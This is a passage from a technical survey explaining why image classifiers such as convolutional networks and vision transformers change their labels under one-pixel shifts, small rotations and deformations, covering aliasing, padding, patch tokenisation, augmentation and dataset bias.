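where the $x_i$ are the sampled positions and $B$ is a fixed interpolating function, such as the sinc function that computes sub-pixel shifts. By the sampling theorem, this requires that the map contain no frequency above half the sampling rate. A stride of $s$ takes $1/s$ samples per pixel, so the limit is $1/(2s)$. With a stride of 2, the finest permissible pattern takes four pixels to complete a cycle.

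For a shiftable map, averaging over the sampled positions is as good as averaging over all of them. Azulay and Weiss prove this by summing the interpolation formula over every position:

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i).$$

The constant $K = \sum_x B(x - x_i)$ is the same for every sampled position, because sliding $B$ by whole pixels doesn't change its total. Shifting the picture leaves the full sum on the left unchanged, as the stride-1 proof showed, and adds no new frequencies to the map, so the sampled sum on the right can't change either. The individual values do change, since an eye midway between two sampled positions might produce two moderate responses instead of the one strong response it produced before, but the total is the same.

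The proof also covers movements that differ from place to place, as long as the area each detector covers and the area where it responds both lie within a single region that moves as one.

If the map contains finer detail than the grid can hold, the detail doesn't simply vanish. It reappears disguised as a coarser pattern, which is aliasing. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, state the rule. For $f_s$ samples across the picture, a pattern of $n$ cycles turns into one of

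$$\text{Alias}(n) = n - m f_s,$$

where $m$ is the whole number nearest to $n/f_s$.

With 100 samples, a pattern of 60 cycles becomes one of $60 - 100 = -40$ cycles. The minus sign means that the sampled pattern travels backwards. If the original moves right by a distance $b$, the sampled pattern moves left by $60b/40 = 1.5b$, for the same reason that the wheels of a car in a film can seem to turn the wrong way. A later filter that looks for a coarse pattern of 40 cycles can't distinguish this false one from a real one. Gruver and colleagues also calculate how far the sampled signal departs from correct movement. In one dimension, for a picture that moves at speed $v$, the squared error is

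$$(2\pi v)^2 \sum_n H_n^2\,\big(\text{Alias}(n) - n\big)^2,$$

where $H_n$ is the strength of the pattern with $n$ cycles. Patterns below the limit add nothing, since for them $\text{Alias}(n) = n$.

### Why blurring first is not enough

Zhang's anti-aliased networks blur each map before sampling it, to remove the fine detail that would cause aliasing. This isn't a complete solution, because ReLU can create new frequencies. It would be complete in a network made only of filters, since a filter can weaken a frequency but can't create one.

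Azulay and Weiss show the difference with a row of seven numbers that has a single 1 in the fourth position, and a copy in which the 1 is one place to the left. They blur both rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, subtract 5 and set negative results to zero.

| Step | Original row | Its sum | Shifted row | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
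| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Sample | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU, threshold 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The blur works as intended up to the sampling step, and both rows total 8. But the original row now has two moderate values where the shifted row has one high value, so a threshold between the two heights removes the moderate values and keeps the high one. Azulay and Weiss print the surviving value as 6, whereas a ReLU with a threshold of 5 gives $\max(0, 6-5) = 1$. Either way, the rows' sums differ after thresholding.

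The totals agree after sampling because the blur completely removes the pixel-by-pixel zigzag ($1 - 4 + 6 - 4 + 1 = 0$). But the blur still passes a quarter of the signal at one cycle in four pixels, the limit for a stride of 2. The sampled row therefore isn't strictly shiftable, although Azulay and Weiss describe it that way, and one might blame the failure on a poor blur.

Their appendix addresses this objection by repeating the calculation with an ideal filter, which removes everything above the limit and nothing below it. After sampling, the original row is a single 1 among zeros, while the shifted row is an endless series whose central values are about $-0.21$, $0.64$, $0.64$ and $-0.21$. Each row sums to exactly 1. A ReLU with a threshold between 0.64 and 1 leaves something of the original row but nothing of the shifted one. In this example, the sampled map is shiftable until the ReLU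 is applied.

The architecture does not guarantee stability because its nonlinear functions add frequencies. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta$. ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth curve, and Michaeli and colleagues point out that such corners contain arbitrarily high frequencies. Applying ReLU on a finer grid reduces the aliasing these frequencies cause, but no finite grid removes it.

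In a network with strides, ordinary nonlinear functions such as ReLU cause errors for whole-pixel shifts as well as sub-pixel ones. ReLU commutes exactly with shifts by whole steps of the grid on which it operates, but from the first stride on, a one-pixel shift of the image is only a fraction of a step. After five strides of 2, it is 1/32 of a step.

Later layers can't fix the problem once the network has sampled. Azulay and Weiss show that sampling a map and then running the remaining layers gives the same result as running those layers on the full map, with their filters spread out to match, and sampling at the end. High frequencies that a later ReLU creates can therefore cause aliasing at the earlier stride. They identify one arrangement that guarantees stability under whole-pixel shifts, in which the network keeps a stride of 1 throughout, blurs the last map and only then samples it.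 But such a network needs nearly as much computation as one with no strides.

### Sensitivity at different depths

If strides and nonlinear functions cause the instability, it should build up from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss tested this in three networks, including the 134-layer InceptionResNetV2. They kept each network fixed and trained readouts at various depths, which are small classifiers that predict the ImageNet label from the output of one intermediate layer. Then they moved the crop by one pixel and counted how many predicted labels changed.

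Readouts from early layers changed their label less than 5 per cent of the time. The rate rose with depth, as did the average change in the probability of the original label, so the rise isn't due only to more frequent near-ties. But strides may not be the whole cause, because deeper readouts also draw on different features. A classifier that uses little more than colour and coarse texture could be steady because a one-pixel shift hardly alters those, while the deeper readouts make finer distinctions that are easier to upset.

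The feature maps support the explanation from sampling. Azulay and Weiss plotted maps from several depths as an object moved vertically. VGG16's last map was blurred. Its response did not shift cleanly with the object, but its total seemed to stay about the same for that picture. In the two more modern networks, the deep maps were sharper, and the final ones responded when the object was in one position but not at all when it was in another, much like the eye detector.

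Gruver and colleagues measured each layer's share of the error directly. They shift the input of a layer $f$ by a tiny distance $t$, apply the layer, shift the result back, and record how fast the result changes as $t$ leaves zero:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\, \tau_{-t}\, f(\tau_t x).$$

The Lie derivative is zero for an equivariant layer. Because the method uses shifts of a fraction of a pixel, it detects errors from nonlinear functions that a test with whole-pixel shifts misses. On 100 ImageNet pictures, much of the equivariance error in pretrained convolutional networks came from downsampling and nonlinear functions, as the theory predicts. For ResNet50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same when Gruver and colleagues rotated or enlarged the pictures as when they shifted them, which suggests that aliasing disrupts equivariance to small transformations of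 every kind.

### How the borders reveal position

Most convolutional networks surround each map with zeros, so that a filter centred on an edge pixel has values to multiply beyond the edge. This zero padding invalidates the stride-1 proof even when no layer has a stride above 1.

A filter that copies every value one place to the left turns the row 0, 0, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0. It turns 1, 0, 0, 0 into all zeros, because the 1 moves past the edge. The largest value in the output is 1 for the first row and 0 for the second, so the result of taking the maximum depends on where the 1 was, even though taking the maximum ignores position.

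Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that training finds such filters. Their network had one layer with a single filter of 5 by 5 weights, zero padding, a ReLU and a global maximum. Its task was to say whether a small image patch lay at the top left or the bottom right of a picture. A shift-invariant network could only guess, but this one was always right. They also counted how many outputs each pixel affects. With a filter $2k+1$ pixels wide, the pixel at position $a$ in a row affects

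$$C(a) = \begin{cases} a + k & \text{for } a \le k,\\ 2k+1 & \text{away from the edges,}\end{cases}$$

and the far edge mirrors the near one. For a width of five, the counts begin 3, 4, 5, 5. Wrapping the filters around the picture makes all the counts equal.

In a deep network, the effect of the image's edges reaches far inward because each layer carries it a little further. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black canvas and added black borders of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations when the border was 128 pixels wide. An effect with that reach could cover an entire 224-by-224-pixel image, since no pixel in it is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

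Networks trained only to recognise objects also contain information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze pretrained networks and trained a small readout to produce the same left-to-right ramp for every picture. When the readout worked directly from pixels, its output had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the ramp on natural photographs. The correlation was 0.74 with features from VGG16 and 0.93 with features from ResNet-152. In VGG16, it rose from 0.10 with the first block of layers alone to 0.66 with the last block alone.

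When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.38. That drop alone is weak evidence, because removing the padding also disrupts a network trained with it. The case is stronger because adding a border of zeros to the pixel-based readout raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.27 with a one-pixel border and to 0.40 with a two-pixel border.

*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, concludes that a network without padding can't encode position at all. Kayhan and van Gemert seem to conclude the opposite, that convolution without padding exposes position most. The two claims concern different things. Without padding, the network computes every output from real pixels in the same way, so no value in the map marks the edge. But pixels near the edge affect fewer outputs, so a pattern there may contribute less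 to the total.

Global averaging doesn't erase position. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), the network encodes position in its channels, the parallel feature maps in a layer. If one map responds more to objects on the left and another to objects on the right, their averages still indicate which side an object is on, even though averaging removes the coordinates.

Some older designs, such as VGG16, have no global average and instead flatten their last maps into one list, which feeds fully connected layers that give every position its own weights. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested shifts of up to 50 pixels on 160 ImageNet categories. The average loss of accuracy relative to the centred picture was 0.09 for VGG16 and 0.06 for a version with a global average in place of those layers, so two thirds of the loss remained. This suggests that the layers play a smaller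 role than the researchers claim when they call them the primary source of position sensitivity.

Borders are not the main cause of the one-pixel failures. Michaeli and colleagues tested a baseline ConvNeXt with wrap-around filters and cyclic shifts, which eliminate borders. Whole-pixel shifts still changed 5.2 per cent of its predictions. Padding probably matters more for long movements, which take an object from one part of the frame to another.

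### The same problem in vision transformers

Transformers rarely shrink their maps step by step, but most start with one very large stride. Cutting a picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches and turning each into a token is the same calculation as a convolution with a stride of 16. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) observe that a row cut into patches of length $L$ has exactly $L$ different sets of tokens, depending on where the cuts fall. A square picture cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches therefore has 256 sets, and only 1 in 256 whole-pixel shifts keeps the same tokens and changes only their positions.

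Position codes can break equivariance even for shifts by whole tokens. An absolute code is tied to a place in the grid, so a token's code changes when it moves. Relative codes depend only on the offset between two tokens, and papers disagree about whether they preserve equivariance. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023), in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, list them among the parts that break it, while Michaeli and Soudry hold that they preserve it for shifts by whole tokens. Work by Rojas-Gomez and colleagues makes it possible to reconcile the two claims. In a row of 14 tokens, the last is 13 places after the first. After a cyclic shift by one token, the last has wrapped round to the start and is one place before the first, so the code for that pair changes. The codes stay the same for all pairs in which neither token wraps round.

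Self-attention behaves differently from these parts. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token, and collects them as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. With $d$ numbers in each query, the layer outputs

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the tokens change places, the outputs change places in the same way and are otherwise identical. Shifts by whole tokens therefore do no damage here.

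When the image shifts by a fraction of a token, the exponential in softmax causes the same problem as ReLU. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this is the obstacle by removing softmax, which makes the output $Q(K^\top V)$. Each entry of $K^\top V$ sums, over all tokens, the product of two signals that shift together. For band-limited signals under a cyclic shift, that sum is constant even when the shift is fractional. $Q$ shifts with the image, so the output does too. With softmax, the network applies an exponential to every match score before summing over the tokens, which creates new frequencies and makes the sum depend on where the grid lies.

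Michaeli and Soudry measured the failure rates of XCiT, a transformer that sums over tokens to build a small table comparing features, then applies softmax to that table. They prove that this operation does not cause instability, so XCiT's unstable predictions must come from other parts, such as the step that cuts the image into patches.

Two other common operations act on each token separately. Normalisation rescales a token by the spread of its own values, and the small network after attention applies a nonlinear function to each number. Both commute with shifts by whole tokens but not with shifts by a fraction of a token. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, uses the same kind of normalisation, so the problem isn't limited to transformers.

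Designs that save computation add further sources of instability. In Swin, tokens attend only to others in the same window, and the windows stay fixed when the picture moves, so a one-token shift gives some tokens new neighbours in their window. Swin also merges adjacent tokens between stages, which is another stride. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues note that after tokens are merged in pairs, a one-token shift should move the output by half a position, which the grid cannot represent.

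In the table below, a step is one pixel for the cutting of patches and one token for everything else.

| Component | Shift by whole steps | Shift by a fraction of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting into patches | Breaks, except for multiples of the patch size | Breaks |
| Absolute position codes | Breaks | Breaks |
| Relative position codes | Preserved, except across a cyclic seam | No guarantee |
| Attention within windows | Breaks, except for multiples of the window size | Breaks |
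| Merging of tokens | Breaks, except for multiples of the merging factor | Breaks |
| Global softmax attention | Preserved | Breaks |
| Normalisation of each token | Preserved | Breaks |
| Pointwise nonlinear function | Preserved | Breaks |

For a one-pixel shift, the right-hand column applies to every component after the patches, because one pixel is a sixteenth of a token's width. Consistent with this, Gruver and colleagues measured vision transformers and found that the step from picture to patches was the largest single contributor, with the remainder spread evenly over normalisation, attention and the small networks between.

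A model can learn to be fairly stable even if its architecture doesn't guarantee stability. Michaeli and Soudry say transformers are less stable than convolutional networks, but Gruver and colleagues found that trained transformers were often more equivariant. The kind of shift may partly explain this conflict, since Gruver and colleagues measure tiny sub-pixel movements, and the plain vision transformer also did comparatively well under fractional shifts in Michaeli and Soudry's tests.

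### From a small internal change to a different label

For most pictures these errors don't alter the label. The label changes only when the change in the scores exceeds the lead of the top label over its nearest rival. With just two labels and a lead of $g$, the probability of the top one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.51, the lead $g$ is only 0.04, and almost any disturbance can reverse it. Moving $p$ from 0.51 to 0.49 takes a change of 0.08 in the lead, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.55 takes a change of 2.7, more than thirty times as much. The slope of $p$ against $g$ is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, so a jump of 0.4 in probability requires the lead to change by at least 1.6.

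A change in a single feature map is unlikely to cause a drastic jump in a classifier's score. ResNet50, for example, computes its scores from the averages of 2,048 maps. If aliasing pushed these averages up and down independently, most of the errors would cancel in the weighted sum. A drastic jump, like the one Shifman and Weiss recorded for a golf ball, requires errors in the same direction across many maps, or errors in a few maps that have a very large influence on the score.

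Gruver and colleagues' decomposition shows where such an influence could arise. For a network with layers $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and an infinitesimal shift,

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{network}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{i}\; \mathcal{L}f_i,$$

where $J_i$ describes how strongly the layers after $f_i$ react to small changes in its output. The later layers can damp an error until it is negligible or amplify it into a different answer. The architecture determines which layers can produce errors, but their size and the factors $J_i$ depend on the weights, so two copies of one design can differ in stability, as Azulay and Weiss's copies of VGG16 did.

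## Why does training on shifted images not remove the effect?

Training on shifted copies makes networks more stable, but mainly on pictures that resemble the training set. In tests of older convolutional networks, a one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the predicted label of a typical ImageNet photograph, but changed it for nearly three in ten of the least typical ones.

### What the training loss measures

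Strides and nonlinear functions can make a network unstable, but they don't have to. If its filters responded mainly to low frequencies, its feature maps would be close to shiftable. Training on random crops should favour such filters, because the network gets a new random crop each time it processes a photograph and is as likely to get one view as the view one pixel to the side. A 224-pixel crop fits into a 256-pixel picture at $33 \times 33 = 1{,}089$ positions.

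Azulay and Weiss explain the failure by what training minimises. With augmentation, this quantity, the loss, is

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\,\ell\big(f(T(x_i, \Delta)),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training pictures, $y_i$ their labels, $f$ now stands for the network's scores, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. Every term contains a training picture. A network that labels all the shifted copies of these $N$ pictures correctly can bring the loss close to zero, whatever it does with other pictures. Azulay and Weiss expect some of the stability to carry over to new pictures, but perhaps only to similar ones. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) draws the same distinction: augmentation minimises an average error over transformed copies, which is different from finding a function that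 the transformation leaves unchanged.

Training also calculates the loss separately for each crop of a picture, without comparing crops. If the correct label gets a probability $p$ of 0.99 on one crop and 0.90 on the next, the usual loss, $-\ln p$, is 0.01 for the first and 0.11 for the second. Both are small, so training does little to close the gap between the two probabilities.

### Where objects appear in ImageNet

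This matters more because the training pictures don't show objects evenly across positions and sizes. People tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, which is known as photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, using the position of the eyes to locate the head and the distance between them to find its size. Almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss also ran a chi-squared test, a standard check for uneven distributions, on all the ImageNet categories, and they describe the collection as extremely biased in both the position and the size of objects.

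Random crops undo only part of the bias. They move the dog around the frame, and they can make it bigger because software enlarges each crop to the network's input size. But they never make the dog smaller relative to the frame than it was in the photograph, so dogs seen from far away stay rare in training.

This fits the finding that predictions become less stable as an embedded picture shrinks, but the smaller size itself could also explain that finding. A one-pixel shift is 1 per cent of the width of a 100-pixel picture and less than half a per cent of the width of a 220-pixel one. Shrinking also packs the same detail into fewer pixels, which could make aliasing worse.

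### Typical and unusual photographs

A second experiment by Azulay and Weiss avoids this problem by using only crop shifts. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs from outside the training set and measured how typical each one was. Let $\phi(I)$ be the list of averages that ResNet50 computes from its last feature maps. Then

$$\text{typicality}(I) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{J \in N_{10}(I)} \text{corr}\big(\phi(I), \phi(J)\big),$$

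where $N_{10}(I)$ contains the ten training pictures whose features correlate most strongly with those of $I$. A close-up of a dog's face scores high. The same dog at a distance, among several other objects, scores low.

For the most typical photographs, both the share of changed labels and the mean change in probability approached zero. For the least typical, the share of changed labels approached 0.3, about the same as for small pictures on a black canvas, although this test used no canvas. The curves for three different networks were similar, which Azulay and Weiss attribute to the networks sharing the same biased training set.

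However, typical photographs are probably also easier to classify, and that alone could produce the pattern. The network could be just as unstable internally on typical and atypical photographs, because an internal error that would reverse a near-tie between two labels doesn't change a label with a large lead. The mean change in probability has the same problem, since the same small change in the lead moves a probability of 0.99 about 25 times less than one of 0.5.

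Azulay and Weiss also used one network's confidence in its top label to predict how sensitive other networks would be. Confidence seemed to predict sensitivity less well than typicality did, which suggests that typicality isn't just a measure of confidence. But they plotted the two relationships separately and did not compare typical and atypical pictures that the network classified with equal confidence.

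### Does the learned stability carry over?

Azulay and Weiss got more direct evidence by changing the training. Using CIFAR-10, they trained one ResNet50 without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and moved around a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. They then shifted test pictures by one pixel. Augmentation reduced label changes mainly for test pictures prepared the same way as the training pictures. Because they tested the networks on the same pictures, the difficulty of the pictures can't explain the difference. They saw no sign that the networks had learned translation invariance in general.

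Experiments with large rotations are slightly more encouraging. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes networks trained on either handwritten digits or clothing, with every picture also rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Their outputs varied more under these rotations when the pictures came from the dataset they had not been trained on. The size of the increase depended on the training set, possibly because the clothing pictures are more varied. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compared networks trained with rotated pictures to networks with random weights, and concluded that learned invariance extends mildly to unfamiliar data.

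Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, found much stronger carry-over, in this case from small shifts to larger ones. She placed each 32-pixel CIFAR picture at the centre of a 48-pixel canvas filled with the training set's average colour, then enlarged the result to 224 pixels. The test pictures could appear up to eight pixels from the centre in each direction, giving $17 \times 17 = 289$ positions. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 81.8 per cent at the worst position to 90.9 at the best. A version with a different normalisation method, trained with horizontal flips and random shifts of at most four pixels, stayed between 95.6 and 96.0 per cent at every position. Even random shifts of a single pixel during training made convolutional networks almost equally accurate at every position. Transformers and simpler networks without convolution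 needed a wider mix of augmentations.

So networks can learn to handle larger shifts than those they were trained on. Gunasekar also objects to the embedded shifts because the networks had not been trained on padded, shrunken pictures, but that objection doesn't affect the typicality experiment.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Gunasekar's test pictures differ from the training pictures only in position, and Azulay and Weiss would predict stable labels for such familiar pictures. Gunasekar also measured average accuracy, which can stay level while individual labels change. When a shift changes a picture's label, at least one of the two labels must be wrong, so the share of labels that change can be at most the sum of the error rates before and after the shift. For the augmented ResNet-18, that limit is $4.0 + 4.4 = 8.4$ per cent, high enough to allow the roughly 6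 per cent that Azulay and Weiss found for crop shifts in PyTorch networks. Finally, Gunasekar enlarged the canvas from 48 to 224 pixels, so the smallest shift moved the network's input by almost five pixels, and the experiment did not test one-pixel shifts of the input.

### Smooth deformations compared with noise

In 2021, Petrini, Favero and colleagues, in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, made two objections to the earlier shift tests: some used pictures very unlike the training set, and others cropped content away. They proposed testing smooth deformations that keep the whole picture in view, much like stretching a rubber sheet whose edges stay fixed. With coordinates $u$ and $v$ that run from 0 to 1 across the picture, the horizontal displacement is

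$$\tau_u(u,v) = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v),$$

and the vertical displacement has the same form. The sines are zero at the edges. The $C_{ij}$ are random numbers whose variance is proportional to $1/(i^2+j^2)$, so broad movements are stronger than fine ones. In the main tests, the typical displacement at the centre was one pixel.

Petrini and colleagues then compared the network's response to such a deformation with its response to random noise $\eta$ that changes the pixel values by the same total amount:

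$$R_f = \frac{\big\langle \|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2 \big\rangle}{\big\langle \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2 \big\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets stand for a median over pictures and random draws. A value of 1 means the network reacts as strongly to a smooth deformation as to noise. At 0.01, the deformation moves the network's output a tenth as far as noise does.

Before training, $R_f$ was about 1 for every network tested. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks on four datasets, including ImageNet, while fully connected networks stayed at 1 or above. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error $\varepsilon$ followed

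$$\varepsilon \approx 0.2\sqrt{R_f},$$

with a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of the two quantities. An $R_f$ of 0.01 thus goes with an error of about 2 per cent. Petrini and colleagues trained with crops, shifts and flips, but report that their results depended only mildly on these. The networks may therefore have learned much of this stability from the natural variation among training pictures.

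These results refute the claim that networks learn nothing about small movements. However, the ratio can also fall because the response to noise grows, so the results do not show that trained networks respond less to such movements than untrained ones. Petrini and colleagues measured the two responses separately, each relative to the difference between two unrelated pictures. With more training data, the response to noise always grew, while the response to deformations grew or shrank depending on the architecture and the dataset. The response to deformations was also much less closely related to test error than the ratio was.

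The median is also insensitive to rare failures. If a movement changes the labels of 5 per cent of the pictures and barely affects the rest, the median hardly changes. Petrini and colleagues say that the mean supports the same conclusions, but neither statistic measures how often labels change. Their objections also do not refute the earlier evidence. The typicality experiment used the same kind of crops as training, and in the comparison with the repaired ConvNeXt, content entering at the edge of a crop accounted for only about a quarter of the failures.

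### Would more data be enough?

If a classifier is stable only on pictures like those in its training set, a larger and more varied set should make it stable on more pictures. Shifman and Weiss call this approach robustness by large scale and name two advocates. Radford and colleagues, who trained the CLIP encoder on 400 million images paired with text, argue that large, general-purpose pretraining promotes more robust systems. Gunasekar suggests that with extremely large datasets, robustness might come from the size of the dataset itself, but mentions this only to explain the choice of small datasets and does not test it.

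It is unclear how much more data this would take. If pictures varied in $d$ independent ways, the distance from a new picture to its nearest training picture would shrink roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of training pictures. With $d = 20$, a thousand times more pictures would shorten that distance by only 29 per cent. Real photographs are not spread evenly, and networks do more than compare a picture with its neighbours, so this estimate is only a reason to doubt that adding pictures would quickly cover the possible variations.

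The best evidence that scale helps comes from Gruver and colleagues, who used the Lie derivative to measure equivariance error in 410 classifiers. More accurate models generally had smaller errors. Larger models, more training data and better training methods often reduced the error more than Zhang's blurring did. One of the better methods relied largely on mixing images together, which has no obvious connection with shifts. But as Azulay and Weiss's account predicts, the error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

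In Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel test, too, the large ConvNeXt changed its label less often than the small one. But in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) found that reducing a network's capacity increased its learned equivariance, as did augmentation and convolutions. They used a different measure, which may explain part of the conflict.

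The large encoders DINOv2 and OpenCLIP still change labels under one-pixel shifts, and DINOv2 does no better than the large ConvNeXt, so huge training sets have not removed the problem. But these encoders also differ from ConvNeXt in architecture and training objective, so the comparison provides little evidence about the separate effects of model size and amount of data. We can't tell from it how unstable the encoders would have been with less data.

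Research from 2026 also finds that models are sensitive to altered images, though it mostly tests changes other than shifts. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that common edits such as compression and blurring substantially alter the representations of CLIP and DINOv2, but they did not test shifts. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, included cyclic shifts in their tests of vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. The larger models they tested were more accurate but at least as sensitive to altered images as the smaller ones. This need not contradict the trend among classifiers, because much of a larger vision-language model's added size can be in the part that processes language. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) also reports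 failures under rotation and scaling at every model size.

To settle the question, researchers would have to train one architecture on increasingly large samples from the same image collection and count how often a one-pixel shift changes the predicted label, separately for typical and unusual pictures. No one seems to have published such an experiment with a modern encoder.

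## What do small rotations do?

An adversary who can rotate photographs by up to 30 degrees reduces the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 76 to 45 per cent. But anyone would notice a 30-degree tilt. For rotations of a few degrees, much of the recent evidence comes from attempts to prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same at every angle in a range. These proofs work well for handwritten digits but mostly fail for more realistic pictures, and a failed proof leaves open whether the prediction changes.

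### What rotation adds to a shift

Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. Points in a square image are on average about 0.38 of the width from the centre, so in an image 224 pixels wide they move an average of 1.5 pixels at 1 degree, 7.5 pixels at 5 degrees and 44 pixels at 30 degrees.

Rotating a picture requires interpolation, which blurs it unevenly. At 1 degree, the displacement grows by one pixel every 57 pixels across the picture. Zones where pixels land almost on the grid stay sharp, and these recur every 57 pixels with blurrier zones between them.

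Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame and leaves empty triangles that software has to fill. For a square picture, the share of the content that leaves the frame is

$$\frac{\sin\theta + \cos\theta - 1}{\sin\theta + \cos\theta + 1},$$

which is 0.9 per cent at 1 degree, 4 per cent at 5 degrees and 15 per cent at 30 degrees. A one-pixel crop shift replaces less than half a per cent.

Convolution has no built-in equivariance to rotation, even with a stride of 1. Write $R_\theta$ for a rotation, $\psi$ for a filter and $\star$ for sliding the filter across the picture. Away from the borders, and ignoring interpolation,

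$$\psi \star (R_\theta x) = R_\theta\big[(R_{-\theta}\psi) \star x\big].$$

The rotated picture gives the map that a differently oriented filter would have produced from the original, turned by $\theta$. The two filters are the same only if $\psi$ looks the same from every angle. For a filter that measures how brightness changes from left to right, turning a vertical edge by $\theta$ multiplies the response by $\cos\theta$, so the response falls by 0.4 per cent at 5 degrees and 13 per cent at 30 degrees. Filters that are more selective for orientation lose more. At 1 degree, though, the changed orientation probably matters less than the movement of the pixels, which causes aliasing just as a shift does.

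### The smallest change that alters the label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, searched for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label for a given picture. Since degrees and pixels can't be added together, they measured how much the picture changes on the way from the original to its transformed copy. If $\gamma(t)$ is a gradual path of transformations and $I_{\gamma(t)}$ the picture at each stage, the length of the path is

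$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\|\frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)}\Big\|\,dt.$$

The stability score is the length of the shortest path to a changed label, divided by the norm of the picture. It uses path length because the ordinary $\ell_2$ distance between the original and transformed pictures stops growing once the object has moved completely off its old position.

Their program starts from the unaltered picture and works outwards through a grid of transformations until the label changes. On CIFAR-10, they tested a three-layer convolutional network with combinations of shifts, rotations and changes of size. For pictures with average or lower scores, the transformed copy was hard to tell from the original. The grid's steps were half a pixel for shifts but $\pi/20$ radians (9 degrees) for rotations, so the program never tried a rotation smaller than 9 degrees, and the least visible changes may have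 consisted mainly of shifts.

The scores also showed that a network can become much more stable without becoming much more accurate. Adding the third layer greatly raised the network's stability score but reduced its error only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent.

Searching a grid becomes slow when the transformations have many parameters. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard therefore used gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the scores, in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017). Their program, ManiFool, uses geometric transformations to move an image step by step towards the point where its label changes. This made it practical to test networks trained on ImageNet. In one example, an imperceptible transformation changed AlexNet's label for a horse from "sorrel" to "basset", a breed of dog.

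Deeper networks were more stable within the same family of designs, but not across families. For example, ResNet-18 was less stable than VGG-16, which has fewer layers. These results don't give a failure rate for small rotations, because Kanbak and colleagues combined rotations with other transformations and measured the combined transformations by path length, not degrees.

### Rotations of up to 30 degrees

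Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to roughly 10 per cent of their width. In an exhaustive search, they tried 31 angles, 2 degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes $31 \times 5 \times 5 = 775$ combinations.

A standard ResNet-50 labelled 76 per cent of the unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 31 per cent of the pictures kept a correct label under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift. With rotations alone, 45 per cent did, and with shifts alone, 60 per cent. A single random rotation lowered accuracy only to 68 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93 to 3 per cent in the worst case, and to 25 per cent with rotations alone.

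These figures don't show that networks are inherently more sensitive to rotation than to shifts. The shifts moved the 299-pixel-wide pictures by at most 24 pixels in each direction, whereas a 30-degree rotation moves the average point by 59 pixels. The figures also don't show what happens at small angles, because each covers the full 30 degrees.

Some stability seems to carry over from shifts to rotations. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the ImageNet network without random crops, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76 to 71 per cent, and its worst-case accuracy under rotation fell further, from 45 to 34 per cent.

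To check whether the lost corners caused the errors, they also trained new networks on pictures padded with enough black canvas to keep all the content in view. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet fell to 24 per cent for rotations alone and 15 per cent for all the combinations, whereas it should have risen if missing content had caused the errors.

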